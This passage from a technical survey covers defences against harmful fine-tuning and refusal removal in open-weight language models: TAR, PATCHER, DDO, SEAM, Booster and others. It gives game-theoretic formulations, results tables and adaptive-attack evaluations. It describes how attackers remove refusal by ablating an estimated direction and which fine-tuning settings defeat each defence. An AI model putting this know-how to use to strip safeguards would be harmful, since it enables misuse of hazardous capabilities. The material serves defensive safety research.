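An undefended provider releases θ₀ = 0, and the attack succeeds on the third step, when θ reaches 0.271. To make the attack take longer, the provider has to start further from 1, which reduces the model's capability. The defence holds for T steps if θ₀ is at most 1 − 0.8/0.9^T.

| Steps to survive | Highest safe start | Capability loss | True Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
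| 5 | −0.355 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 10 | −1.29 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 20 | −5.58 | 15.6 | 0.12 |

Withstanding 20 steps instead of 5 requires about 250 times as much capability loss. A capability floor therefore limits the attacks a provider can withstand. If the provider accepts a capability loss of at most 1, it can withstand 10 steps. Raising the maximum loss to 2 adds only two more steps.

A provider that prepares for 5 steps gets little protection against a longer attack. From a start of −0.355, the attack succeeds on the sixth step, and after 20 steps θ is 0.835, compared with 0.878 without any defence. The two values are close because the fraction of the provider's initial change that remains after T steps is the Jacobian, 0.9^T. After 20 steps, 12% of the change from 0 to −0.355 remains.

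The shortcut sets this fraction to 1, as if the whole change survived. Suppose the provider starts from 0 and simulates 5 steps. The attack ends at 0.41, which is 0.21 too high, so the provider using the shortcut lowers the start by 0.21. The next attack ends at 0.286 and still succeeds, because only 0.59 of the change survives. The provider needed to lower the start by 0.21/0.59, or 0.355. With 20 steps, the shortcut gives a start of −0.68, but the provider needs −5.58.

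Repeating the simulation and correcting the starting point each time eventually gives the right answer. With 5 attack steps, each correction leaves 41% of the remaining error, so a few rounds are enough. With 20 steps, each correction leaves 88%, so more than a quarter of the original error remains after ten corrections.

Repetition does not help if the provider is trading capability against safety in a weighted sum. Suppose the provider minimizes θ₀²/2 + θ₂₀, where θ₀²/2 is the capability loss and θ₂₀ is the position after 20 attack steps. The exact derivative is θ₀ + 0.12, so training with it stops at −0.12. The shortcut gives θ₀ + 1 and stops at −1. The capability loss is then 0.5 instead of 0.007, and the attack still succeeds easily, ending at 0.76 instead of 0.86. The provider gives up too much capability because the shortcut counts protection that the attack will remove.

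*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* gives an upper bound on this error. If M is the greatest curvature of the harmful loss along the attack and ηM is below 1, the shortcut differs from the true meta-gradient by at most (1 − ηM)^(−T) − 1 times the length of the true meta-gradient. In the one-parameter model, ηM is 0.1 and the error equals this bound, which is 0.69 times the length of the true meta-gradient after 5 steps and 7.2 times after 20. When the bound is less than the length of the true meta-gradient, a small enough update with the shortcut is guaranteed to improve the true objective. In this model, the guarantee holds for attacks of up to 6 steps.

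The shortcut has the right sign when there is only one weight, but it can point the wrong way when there are many. Suppose each attack step shrinks a change in one weight by 10% and a change in another by 1%. After 20 steps, 12% of the first change and 82% of the second remain. A provider using the exact meta-gradient would focus on the second weight, whose change lasts longer, but one using the shortcut would treat both changes as equally durable.

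The same analysis covers a simulated attack shorter than the real one. For small learning rates, one term in the error bound is proportional to the difference in length and disappears when the provider simulates the full attack. Another is proportional to the length of the real attack and remains because the shortcut ignores the Jacobian. This supports simulating longer attacks, but the analysis assumes that the simulated and real attackers use the same data and learning rate, which is unlikely if the real attacker chooses them after seeing the defence.

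### Where researchers use the Stackelberg name

Most papers on harmful fine-tuning use the bilevel form or just describe the order of moves, without calling the problem a Stackelberg game. Fan and colleagues come close by labeling the model "leader" and the adversary "follower", but they present the problem as robust optimization.

The name "Stackelberg" is more common in neighbouring fields. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) lists Stackelberg models of training on human preferences, reducing toxic output, preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model. It lists none of harmful fine-tuning. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender leads by choosing a response, and the attacker follows with the next prompt. The defender also leads in *A First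 Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023). That game is closer to harmful fine-tuning because the attackers, who control some of the devices, interfere with training.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reverses the roles, with the attacker as the leader, who plants bad data, and the model's developer as the follower, who trains on it. That order would suit a fine-tuning service only if the provider had fixed no policy in advance.

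### An explicit game about removing refusal

Muhamed and colleagues write out a full Stackelberg game for open-weight models, but their attacker removes refusal directly instead of fine-tuning. Such attacks work because refusal often depends on a few directions in a model's internal activations. The attacker estimates a direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then removes it. The defence, Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), edits a few neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a large decoy signal. The attacker's estimate then picks up the decoy, so removing the estimated direction leaves most of the refusal mechanism in place.

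In their game, θ is the provider's edit to the weights. With the symbols used above, the payoffs are:

- **Attacker, to maximize:** H(θ, a) − λ × max(0, τ_A − U(θ, a)) − c(a)
- **Provider, to minimize:** H(θ, a) + μ × max(0, τ_P − U(θ, ∅)) + C(θ)

H(θ, a) is the ASR after the attack. The attacker's next term is a penalty for damaging the model, which is zero while capability is at or above τ_A and grows in proportion to any shortfall. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about that shortfall, and c(a) is the cost of the attack. The provider's objective has a similar penalty, with weight μ, that applies if the edit lowers capability below τ_P before any attack, and C(θ) is the cost of the edit.

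As an invented example, suppose τ_A is 6 points on MT-Bench and every attack costs 0.05. A mild attack reaches an ASR of 0.5 and leaves the model at 6.5 points, so it is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to the attacker. A harsh attack reaches an ASR of 0.8 but leaves the model at 4 points, which is 2 points below τ_A. If λ is 0.2, the harsh attack is worth 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, so the attacker prefers the mild one and the provider faces an ASR of 0.5. If λ is 0.1, the harsh attack is worth 0.55, so the attacker prefers it and the provider faces an ASR of 0.8.

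The provider's payoff does not include the attacker's costs, so the game is not zero-sum, and attacks that are equally good for the attacker can give the provider different payoffs. Muhamed and colleagues use the pessimistic convention, which assumes that the attacker chooses whichever of these attacks is worst for the provider.

They also define a simpler score, the highest ASR among attacks that keep capability at or above τ_A. They call a defence deterrent if this score is below a chosen level. The term is slightly misleading because the score ignores the cost of attacking, so a defence can count as deterrent even when an attack is still worthwhile for the attacker.

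DDO does not solve this game directly. During its optimization, the provider adjusts the decoys to mislead a simulated attacker who estimates the refusal direction once. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the term that contains this simulation raises the ASR under the standard attack from 1.8% to 43.2%, compared with 85.1% with no defence.

Across six model families, DDO holds the ASR below 10% under the standard attack. Muhamed and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by making a new estimate after each removal, for up to eight rounds. They ran this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with these results for DDO and three defences that rely on further training:

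| Defence | ASR, standard attack | Highest ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 75% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 65% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 58% |

The ranking of the four defences under the standard attack is reversed under the adaptive one. A provider that relied on the standard test would choose Circuit Breakers, the weakest of the four against an attacker who adapts. The two figures for DDO, 1.8% and 65%, come from different versions of the method, because the adaptive test used one with more varied decoys. The gap is far too large for that difference alone to explain, and the other defences have gaps of a similar size.

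The adaptive attacker loses some capability. After eight rounds, the DDO model scores 5.82 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack. Whether 65% counts as a success therefore depends on τ_A. An attacker who accepts a score of 5.5 would keep the full gain, while one who requires 7 might have to stop earlier. The ReFAT model falls to 2.46 after a single round, so its low ASR at that stage is partly due to lost capability.

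Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the refusal mechanism an attacker can remove using a fixed estimate of it, but they do not claim that the limit holds against an attacker who keeps making new estimates. They also exclude fine-tuning from their threat model because they consider ready-made tools for removing refusal easier to use. Their payoffs would still apply to harmful fine-tuning if a stood for a training run and c(a) for the price of its data and computing power, but their experiments do not show whether DDO would still work after such a run.

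## How do defences simulate the attacker during training?

A provider that builds its defence into the weights cannot compute the attacker's best response, so it must train against a substitute. This may be a small disturbance to the model, a single harmful training step or a run of several hundred steps. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences, most of them published since 2025, into four templates by how each represents the future attack.

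All four templates start from the alignment loss, L_align, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks alone, and L_h is the harmful loss. The provider chooses the coefficients α, β and λ.

| Template | Substitute for the attacker | What the provider minimizes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | The worst change δ from a limited set Δ | L_align(θ + δ) for the worst δ in Δ, plus λL_c(θ) | Vaccine |
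| Removal of harmful information | An attacker who builds on features already in the model | L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | RepNoise |
| Simulated attack | A fine-tuning run that ends at weights z_T | L_align(θ) + λR(z_T) | TAR |
| Coupling | An attacker who follows the harmful gradient | L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ) | SEAM |

### Small disturbances

Vaccine (2024) targets the drift in a model's activations that Huang and colleagues observed during harmful fine-tuning. During safety training, it disturbs the activations at every layer by a limited amount, in a direction that weakens refusals, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Other methods in this group disturb the weights instead. VAA (2025) first runs a trial attack to find which refusals are most easily lost, then emphasizes those examples in training.

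An attacker can train past these bounds, just as it can train past the limit ρ in the formulation by Fan and colleagues. In the one-parameter model, the attack succeeds once θ passes 0.2, so a provider that prepares for any change of up to 0.5 releases θ = −0.3. The attack moves θ by 0.45 in four steps and by 0.53 in five, so it succeeds on the fifth step.

### Removing what the attacker would build on

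RepNoise (2024), another method from Rosati and colleagues, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. The penalty R_purge measures how far the activations are from noise at each layer. The provider minimises this distance and also raises the harmful loss directly through the term −βL_h. The harmful gradient should then carry little information about how to restore the harmful behaviour. However, the provider can only scramble features the model has before release, and an attacker may be able to build new ones.

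*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that suppressing a model's answers can leave it easy to retrain. The researchers took a small model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors and applied four existing unlearning methods, using a few of those facts as examples of what to suppress. They then trained each version on other facts about the same authors. Extraction strength, a measure of how readily the model reproduced these facts, rose from 0.032 to 0.257 with one method and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another.

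One defence uses a short simulated attack to choose which channels inside the network to modify. The provider trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material, notes which channels respond, and returns to the original weights. It then pushes those channels into a range where their output barely changes, so little gradient can pass through them.

The trial run helps predict the real attack. Channels that responded strongly to the provider's sample also tended to change most when the researchers trained on different facts, with a rank correlation of 0.62. But when they completely blocked learning through the top 10% of channels, the model's gain from the attack fell by only 24%, because most of the learning happened through other channels. This experiment tested only the idea behind the defence, and the full method also suppresses forbidden answers.

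### A single step ahead

Booster (2025) simulates one step of the attack. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss. The provider moves the weights a short distance ε against g and penalizes the fall in harmful loss:

R = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − εg/‖g‖) ≈ ε‖g‖.

The approximation on the right holds for small steps, so Booster in effect penalizes the steepness of the harmful loss at the released weights. If the training works, the loss is nearly flat where the attacker starts, and the attacker makes little progress at first. But the penalty covers only the first step, so the loss may become steep a little further on.

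### TAR: a fresh attack for every update

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) was the first method reported to protect a modern chat model against hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues developed it in 2024 to stop attackers from restoring hazardous knowledge and to preserve the model's refusals.

1. The provider applies an initial safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, it trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text line up with fixed random vectors. For refusals, it starts from a model that already refuses.
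2. The provider copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. It draws each attack from a small set. For biosecurity, the set had six attacks, which combined three choices of data with two learning rates.
3. It scores the attacked copy at regular points along the run, for example every fourth step, on text that the simulated attacker did not use. One run can then stand in for attacks of many lengths.
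4. It computes gradients at those points and applies them to the original weights, using the shortcut that ignores the Jacobian.
5. It adds a retain loss, which combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

The provider repeats steps 2 to 5 throughout training, 750 times for hazardous knowledge and 100 times for refusals.

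Tamirisa and colleagues tested the two main stages separately and together on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, where random guessing scores 25%. With only the initial safeguard, the model scored 27.3% on biosecurity before an attack and 61.6% after. With only the training against attacks, it scored 47.3% before and 35.5% after. With both, it scored 28.1% before and 35.2% after. The safeguard hides the knowledge at release, and the training against attacks makes it hard to recover.

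### Why the loss mattered

The score in step 3 made a large difference. The attacker lowers cross-entropy (the usual training loss for language models) on hazardous text. An earlier method, MLAC (2023), reversed this goal by having the provider raise cross-entropy on that text.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this approach. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so training to increase it can become unstable. The model also learned to make the attacker's loss spike in the first few steps, while the loss at later steps stayed low, so a real attacker would keep training until the spike had passed.

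They instead used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words. Entropy is greatest when every word is equally likely. Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 words and word fragments, so its maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. The cross-entropy of a completely even prediction is also about 11.76, whatever the next word turns out to be. Maximum entropy therefore keeps the attacker's loss high but finite.

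With the new loss, the defence eventually worked at every step of the simulated attack. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method, took under 20 steps to bring the loss back to the level at which the knowledge returns.

To preserve refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method based on pairs of answers. The loss is low when the attacked copy prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. Entropy would not suit this purpose, because it would reward random words rather than refusals.

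### What TAR achieved

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and up to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The table gives average scores as percentages. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to the hazard, for the original model and then for the defended model before any attack.

| Hazard | Undefended | Best other method, after attack | TAR, after attack | General knowledge |
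|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR kept hazardous knowledge scores much closer to chance than any other method in the comparison, but it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. The provider can adjust this trade-off by changing the coefficient on the post-attack loss. For biosecurity, reducing it from 4 to 1 raised the general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised the hazardous knowledge score after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

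Some attacks were more effective than these averages suggest. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train only a small set of added parameters, and against some learning rates outside the range it had trained on. An attack that used harmless and hazardous data in sequence also defeated earlier versions of TAR. When they added a similar attack to the training set, the score after such attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

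The results for refusals were much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 63.9% for the model trained with TAR and 72.5% for the original model. Even before any attack, TAR had raised the ASR from 14.7% to 31.4% and lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.1 to 6.3.

Where TAR held back hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also lost much of its general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because preserving capability is up to the attacker, but they note that an honest user could cause the same damage by accidentally including hazardous text. Fine-tuning the biosecurity-protected model on economics did not cause this damage, and raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% while its score on hazardous knowledge rose by only 2 points.

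All these figures come from a corrected version of the paper. After outside researchers found that TAR's protection depended on the order of the attacker's data, Tamirisa and colleagues traced the problem to a software fault that had made their original tests too easy. In the corrected tests, protection was consistent at 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

### PATCHER: one attack for many updates

Simulating longer attacks made TAR's protection last longer, at least up to 64 steps, the most that Tamirisa and colleagues could run with a new attack for each update.

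PATCHER, the defence in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, saves work by using each attack many times. In every round, the provider does three things:

1. It copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for 300 steps.
2. It subtracts the original weights from the attacked ones and stores the difference, δ, which is called the attack vector.
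3. It gives the original model 1,000 updates on safe answers to harmful prompts. Each update reduces the average of two losses, one at the current weights θ and one at θ + δ.

The second loss trains the model to stay safe after someone adds the attack vector to its weights. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence updates, whereas running a new 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million attack steps.

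The stored vector becomes less accurate as the defended model changes. In the one-parameter model, a five-step attack from θ = 0 moves the weight by 0.41. If the provider has since moved θ to −0.1, a new attack would move it by 0.45. The paper's second proposition shows that, for small learning rates, reusing the vector adds only a second-order term to the error bound, which grows with the number of updates.

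In experiments, using each vector for 500 updates instead of 200 raised the attack success rate on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, only slightly, from 8.8% to 11.0%. But using it for 1,000 updates raised the rate to 18.2%. The main results use 1,000 updates, so they do not show PATCHER at its strongest.

### How long should the simulated attack be?

The paper's first proposition gives the formula for the error bound when the simulated attack, of length T_train, is no longer than the real one, of length T_test. With σ as the error relative to the true meta-gradient, the bound for small learning rates η is

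σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + terms of order η².

M₋ is the greatest curvature of the harmful loss, and M₊ is the greatest curvature of the loss on safe answers. G bounds the size of the harmful gradient relative to the gradient on safe answers.

Suppose that ηM₋ is 0.0002, ηM₊G is 0.001 and the real attack lasts 500 steps. If we ignore the higher-order terms, the bound is 0.55 for a simulation of 50 steps, 0.30 for 300 steps and 0.10 for 500. The remaining 0.10 comes from the missing Jacobian.

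In the experiments, PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps, then levelled off. The paper's explanation is that the simulated and real attackers use different data, so their paths diverge more as the attacks get longer.

The amount of harmful data may also matter. The test attack lasted 2,000 steps, but only a fifth of its data was harmful. At four examples per step, the model trained on about 1,600 harmful examples. A simulated attack of 50 steps used only 200, while one of 300 steps used 1,200, which is close to the number in the test attack.

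### PATCHER's results

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with basic instruction training but no safety training. Each test attack mixed 200 harmful examples with 800 mathematics problems and changed all the model's weights. The table gives the ASR, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, for attacks using harmful examples from each of three sources. PATCHER had trained against other examples from the first source, BeaverTails. "Safety training only" means ordinary fine-tuning on the same safe answers.

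| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 51.1% | 55.6% | 57.5% | 1.00 hours |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 65.1% | 63.9% | 1.33 hours |
| Booster | 54.9% | 57.5% | 58.5% | 3.32 hours |
| TAR | 88.1% | 85.1% | 88.8% | 2.50 hours |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 34.6% | 48.1% | 2.25 hours |

PATCHER had the lowest average in every column, but its lead over safety training alone shrank from 30 points on familiar data to 9 on Toxic-DPO. It also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The paper suggests that larger datasets produce more varied attacks, which stored attack vectors represent less well. Extra training on a dataset of fixed size did not close the gap between PATCHER and the other defences.

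None of the three older defences beat ordinary safety training on familiar data. TAR's very poor result may partly reflect its starting point, since its developers had applied it to a model that already refused harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, the comparison used the TAR model its developers had released, which averaged 73.9%, close to the 76.8% for safety training alone. PATCHER averaged 46.0%, more than twice its figure on the small model.

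The size of PATCHER's lead also depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The main results count an answer as harmful if Qwen3-Max gives it the highest of five scores. When four other models judged the answers to the BeaverTails attack, PATCHER still came first, but it beat safety training alone by only 3 to 6 points instead of 30. A student who labelled 650 answers agreed with 74% to 81% of Qwen3-Max's verdicts that an answer was harmful, depending on the set of requests. That gives some support to Qwen3-Max's judgments, but the 30-point lead is much less certain than the ranking.

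PATCHER takes 2.25 times as long as safety training alone and uses about a quarter more memory. A version that runs the attack and the defence in parallel cuts the time to 1.55 hours but needs 91 GB of memory across its processors, compared with 44 GB for the standard version. The two versions perform similarly in most tests, but on one set of requests the parallel version raised the attack success rate (ASR) after the BeaverTails attack from 18.1% to 26.1%.

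### What happens when the attacker changes the settings

The PATCHER paper also tests what it calls adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes one or two choices in the standard attack. The table shows the setting that worked best against PATCHER for each kind of change.

| What the attacker changes | ASR, safety training only | ASR, PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| The order of the data | 44.5% | 30.8% |
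| The harmless data in the mix | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| The loss | 46.8% | 44.6% |
| The optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into updates) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| The learning rate, with low-rank updates | 73.9% | 63.3% |
| The learning rate alone | 79.9% | 64.4% |

In the runs with low-rank updates, which train only an adapter, the attacked PATCHER model still solved 23% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 30% after the standard attack, so it had not collapsed.

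An attacker who could choose any attack in the table would reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 79.9% against ordinary safety training and 64.4% against PATCHER. PATCHER's lead is then about 15 points, half its lead under the standard attack. It still does best of the five defences when each faces the attack that worked best against it in these tests. But against one alternative loss, ordinary safety training did better, with an ASR of 21.3% compared with PATCHER's 28.1%.

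These attacks are all general variations, and none exploits how PATCHER works. An attack designed specifically against PATCHER might do better than 64.4%. The paper proposes training against several learning rates, optimizers and losses, much as TAR samples from a set of attacks. That would cover more of the attacker's options.

### AntiDote: a network that generates attacks

AntiDote (2025) replaces the simulated fine-tuning run with a second neural network. This network takes the model's activations as input and produces a low-rank patch, a compact change to the weights meant to make the model harmful. The provider alternates between training the network to produce more damaging patches and training the model to prefer safe answers with the patches in place. The provider trains the model's ordinary abilities without the patches.

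The generator adapts as the model changes, so it resembles a follower who keeps learning a better response, and it can produce a new attack without hundreds of training steps. But the provider prepares only for changes that fit into a low-rank patch, while an attacker with the weights can change every parameter. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under bounded perturbation in their summary table but discuss it as a simulated attack in their text, and it has features of both.

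### Making the attack damage the model

CTRAP, SDD and SEAM are self-destructing defences, and each ties lost capability to harmful training in a different way.

*CTRAP* (2025) simulates a single harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token in response to ordinary dialogue. The released model should behave normally until someone fine-tunes it in the harmful direction. In the original test, fine-tuning on purely harmful data lowered the harmful loss and sharply raised a measure of the model's collapse. Both changes were slower with a mixture of harmful and benign data, and both measures stayed stable with purely benign data. The design relies on later attack steps having much the same effect as the simulated one.

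SDD (2025) does not simulate an attack. The provider trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent text on an unrelated subject. An attacker who wants real answers has to undo that habit, which is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions. SDD therefore assumes an attacker who trains directly on harmful questions and answers. The provider never measures this damage during training, so the training does not enforce the intended link between harmful fine-tuning and lost ability.

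SEAM, by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, builds the link into the loss. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_b the gradient of the loss on benign tasks. An attack step changes the weights by −ηg_h, which changes the benign loss by about

−η‖g_h‖‖g_b‖cos(g_h, g_b).

The provider trains the model to make the cosine between the gradients of the harmful and benign losses as close to −1 as possible. The gradients then point in opposite directions, so each step that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign one. SEAM also trains the model to refuse, and raises the harmful loss before release so that the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

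Training with the cosine directly would require second derivatives of the loss, which take too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights, but this part of the loss still roughly triples the training time.

SEAM is designed for an attacker who has the weights and can choose the learning rate, the optimizer and the amount of harmful data. On Llama 2 7B, before any attack, it lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. In the main comparison, it had the lowest harmfulness of all the defences at every learning rate. Under the strongest attack, benchmark accuracy fell below 30%, close to guessing on some tasks. Without the cosine term, attacks left accuracy largely intact, so that term seems to cause the collapse.

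SEAM also worked when only 20% of the attacker's data was harmful. Its harmfulness score, an average of a classifier's ratings, was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. General accuracy stayed at 50.8%, so the protection here did not come from self-destruction.

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% while its general accuracy is above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series achieved this, but an attack in another of their tests did. In that test, they built their defence, SEAM, with seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining categories. At the lowest learning rate, harmfulness reached 11.7% and accuracy stayed at 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%.

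The coupling also gives the attacker a reason to train on benign data alongside harmful data, to repair the damage. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that adds a benign-task term to the harmful loss and reported that SEAM remained robust. They left to future work attacks designed to learn particular harmful tasks while preserving the model's capability.

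## What does a test on a fixed poisoned dataset show?

Most of the results in the previous section come from fixed-dataset tests, in which researchers choose the poisoned data and training settings in advance and run the same attack against every defence. This measures the harm from one attack. An attacker who can pick any attack within the same budget will do at least as much harm, so a good score is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker, though it is better evidence about accidents and casual misuse.

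### The usual test

The standard test imitates a customer of a fine-tuning service. Researchers take an ordinary task, such as judging film reviews, and replace a fixed share of the training examples with harmful questions and answers. They fine-tune each defended model on this mixture, using one training program and one or a few combinations of settings. They then report the attack success rate (ASR), or a similar measure of harmfulness, and the model's accuracy on the ordinary task.

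Recent papers still use this test. *MetaDefense* (Jiang and Pan, 2025) trains on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and uses film reviews, news topics and school mathematics as the ordinary tasks. *Surgery* (2026) uses the same number of examples and the same harmful share by default, with one optimizer and one learning rate. *Antibody* (2026) varies the harmful share from 5% to 25%.

Papers can use the same test format and still report results that aren't comparable. Jiang and Pan train only an adapter and make 20 passes through the data, while *Surgery* trains all the model's weights and makes five passes. These are different attacks, even though both papers would describe them as using 10% harmful data.

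Jiang and Pan's method, MetaDefense, trains the model to judge whether a request or its own half-written answer is harmful. The service stops the answer if the model judges either one harmful. They tested the method by varying the format of the harmful requests, both in the fine-tuning data and in the final test. The table gives the ASR on Llama 2 7B, averaged over the three ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Plain requests | Worst of four formats |
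|---|---|---|
| Safety training only | 38.8% | 78.2% |
| RepNoise | 36.3% | 75.2% |
| Vaccine | 25.7% | 71.0% |
| Booster | 3.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaDefense | 1.0% | 7.2% |

On plain requests alone, Booster seems to almost solve the problem. It leads ordinary safety training by 35 points in the first column and 15 in the second.

However, harmful fine-tuning explains only part of the second column. On the news task, the ASR of the ordinary safety-trained model was 79.7% with 10% harmful data in the worst format, but it was 70.3% with no harmful data. The poisoned examples added about 9 points, and the rest came from the request format or from fine-tuning on the ordinary task. Without a clean run for comparison, a reader would have attributed the full 79.7% to the attack.

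Jiang and Pan also report what they call an adaptive attack. To mislead the model's judgement, the attacker adds statements to the data falsely claiming that the harmful requests and answers are harmless. On a small Qwen model, the ASR stayed at or below 0.2%. This attack targets how the defence works, so it is more informative than another learning rate. But it is one idea tried on one model, and they report no attempt to improve it after it failed, whereas a real attacker would probably try something else.

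### A lower bound on the harm

Let a₀ be the attack in the test. Suppose that the attacker could afford it, so cost(a₀) ≤ B, and that it leaves the model capable enough, so U(θ, a₀) ≥ τ_A. The best response maximizes harm over all the attacks that meet these two conditions, and a₀ is one of them. For any best response a* in BR(θ), therefore,

H(θ, a*) ≥ H(θ, a₀).

The test result is a lower bound on the harm the provider should expect from this attacker. Trying more attacks and keeping the highest result can raise the bound but never lower it. The average over several attacks is also a lower bound, but usually a weaker one, because it cannot exceed the highest result.

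Bad results are therefore more conclusive than good ones. If the tested attack reaches an ASR of 80%, the best attack reaches at least 80%, and the defence has failed. If the tested attack reaches 5%, the best attack might reach 6% or 95%. These lower bounds also can't be used to rank defences, because the defence with the smaller bound may still allow more harm under the best attack.

The bound is likely to be loosest for a defence that its developers tuned against the test attack. Tuning lowers H(θ, a₀) directly, but it lowers the harm from the best response only to the extent that the two attacks are alike. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* reports results that fit this pattern for PATCHER, a defence trained against harmful examples from BeaverTails. When the attacker's examples came from Toxic-DPO instead, the ASR on AdvBench rose by 53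 points for PATCHER and by 20 for ordinary safety training.

The attacker might change any choice that the test fixes, including the length of training. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one.

The inequality depends on its assumptions. The test can overstate the harm if it uses more data or computing power than real attackers have. It can also overstate the harm if attackers weigh harm against cost or lost capability, as in the game that Muhamed and colleagues define, because they may then prefer a milder attack than the one tested. The measured ASR is also only an estimate of H(θ, a₀), based on a limited number of prompts and training runs.

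### Accidents and casual attackers

A fixed test suits cases in which nobody adapts their data to defeat the defence. For example, a customer who uploads unfiltered support conversations does not adjust the share of harmful examples until the refusals disappear. That customer cares how the model behaves after training on typical data, so an average over realistic mixtures is a sensible measure. A fixed test also suits the case of someone who runs a common attack with default settings and gives up if it fails.

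The test also leaves out fewer of the attacker's choices when the model is behind a fine-tuning service, because the provider chooses most of the training settings.

Even for a fine-tuning service, whether a defence works can depend on the share of harmful data. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that freezes a model's layers up to a certain depth during fine-tuning. They chose the depth at which restoring the original model's internal state brought refusals back. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the defended Llama 3.1 8B still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its ordinary task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%.

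A test with the share of harmful examples fixed at 5% would have made this defence look sound. Lee and colleagues conclude that it protects a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but not against anyone who chooses that share. With 100 harmful examples and no harmless ones, refusals fell close to zero on all six models they tested. Freezing still had some effect, since a safety classifier rated fewer answers unsafe than it did without freezing.

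Limited protection can be worth having if the provider states its limits. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare such protection to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

### RepNoise and TAR under small changes

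Qi and colleagues showed how loose the bound from a fixed test can be. They retested the RepNoise and TAR models that the developers had released, attacking them only by fine-tuning, as the developers had assumed. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original TAR paper had claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 test attacks. The corrected TAR figures in the previous section replaced that claim.

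The original RepNoise test always presented the attacker's examples in the same order, so it had no randomness. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples into a different random order each time. The published results fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

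Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, again with five seeds each. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, which is no better than guessing. The original paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues also found that a software library could undo the shuffling in TAR's code and override the chosen seed. This is probably the fault that Tamirisa and colleagues later corrected.

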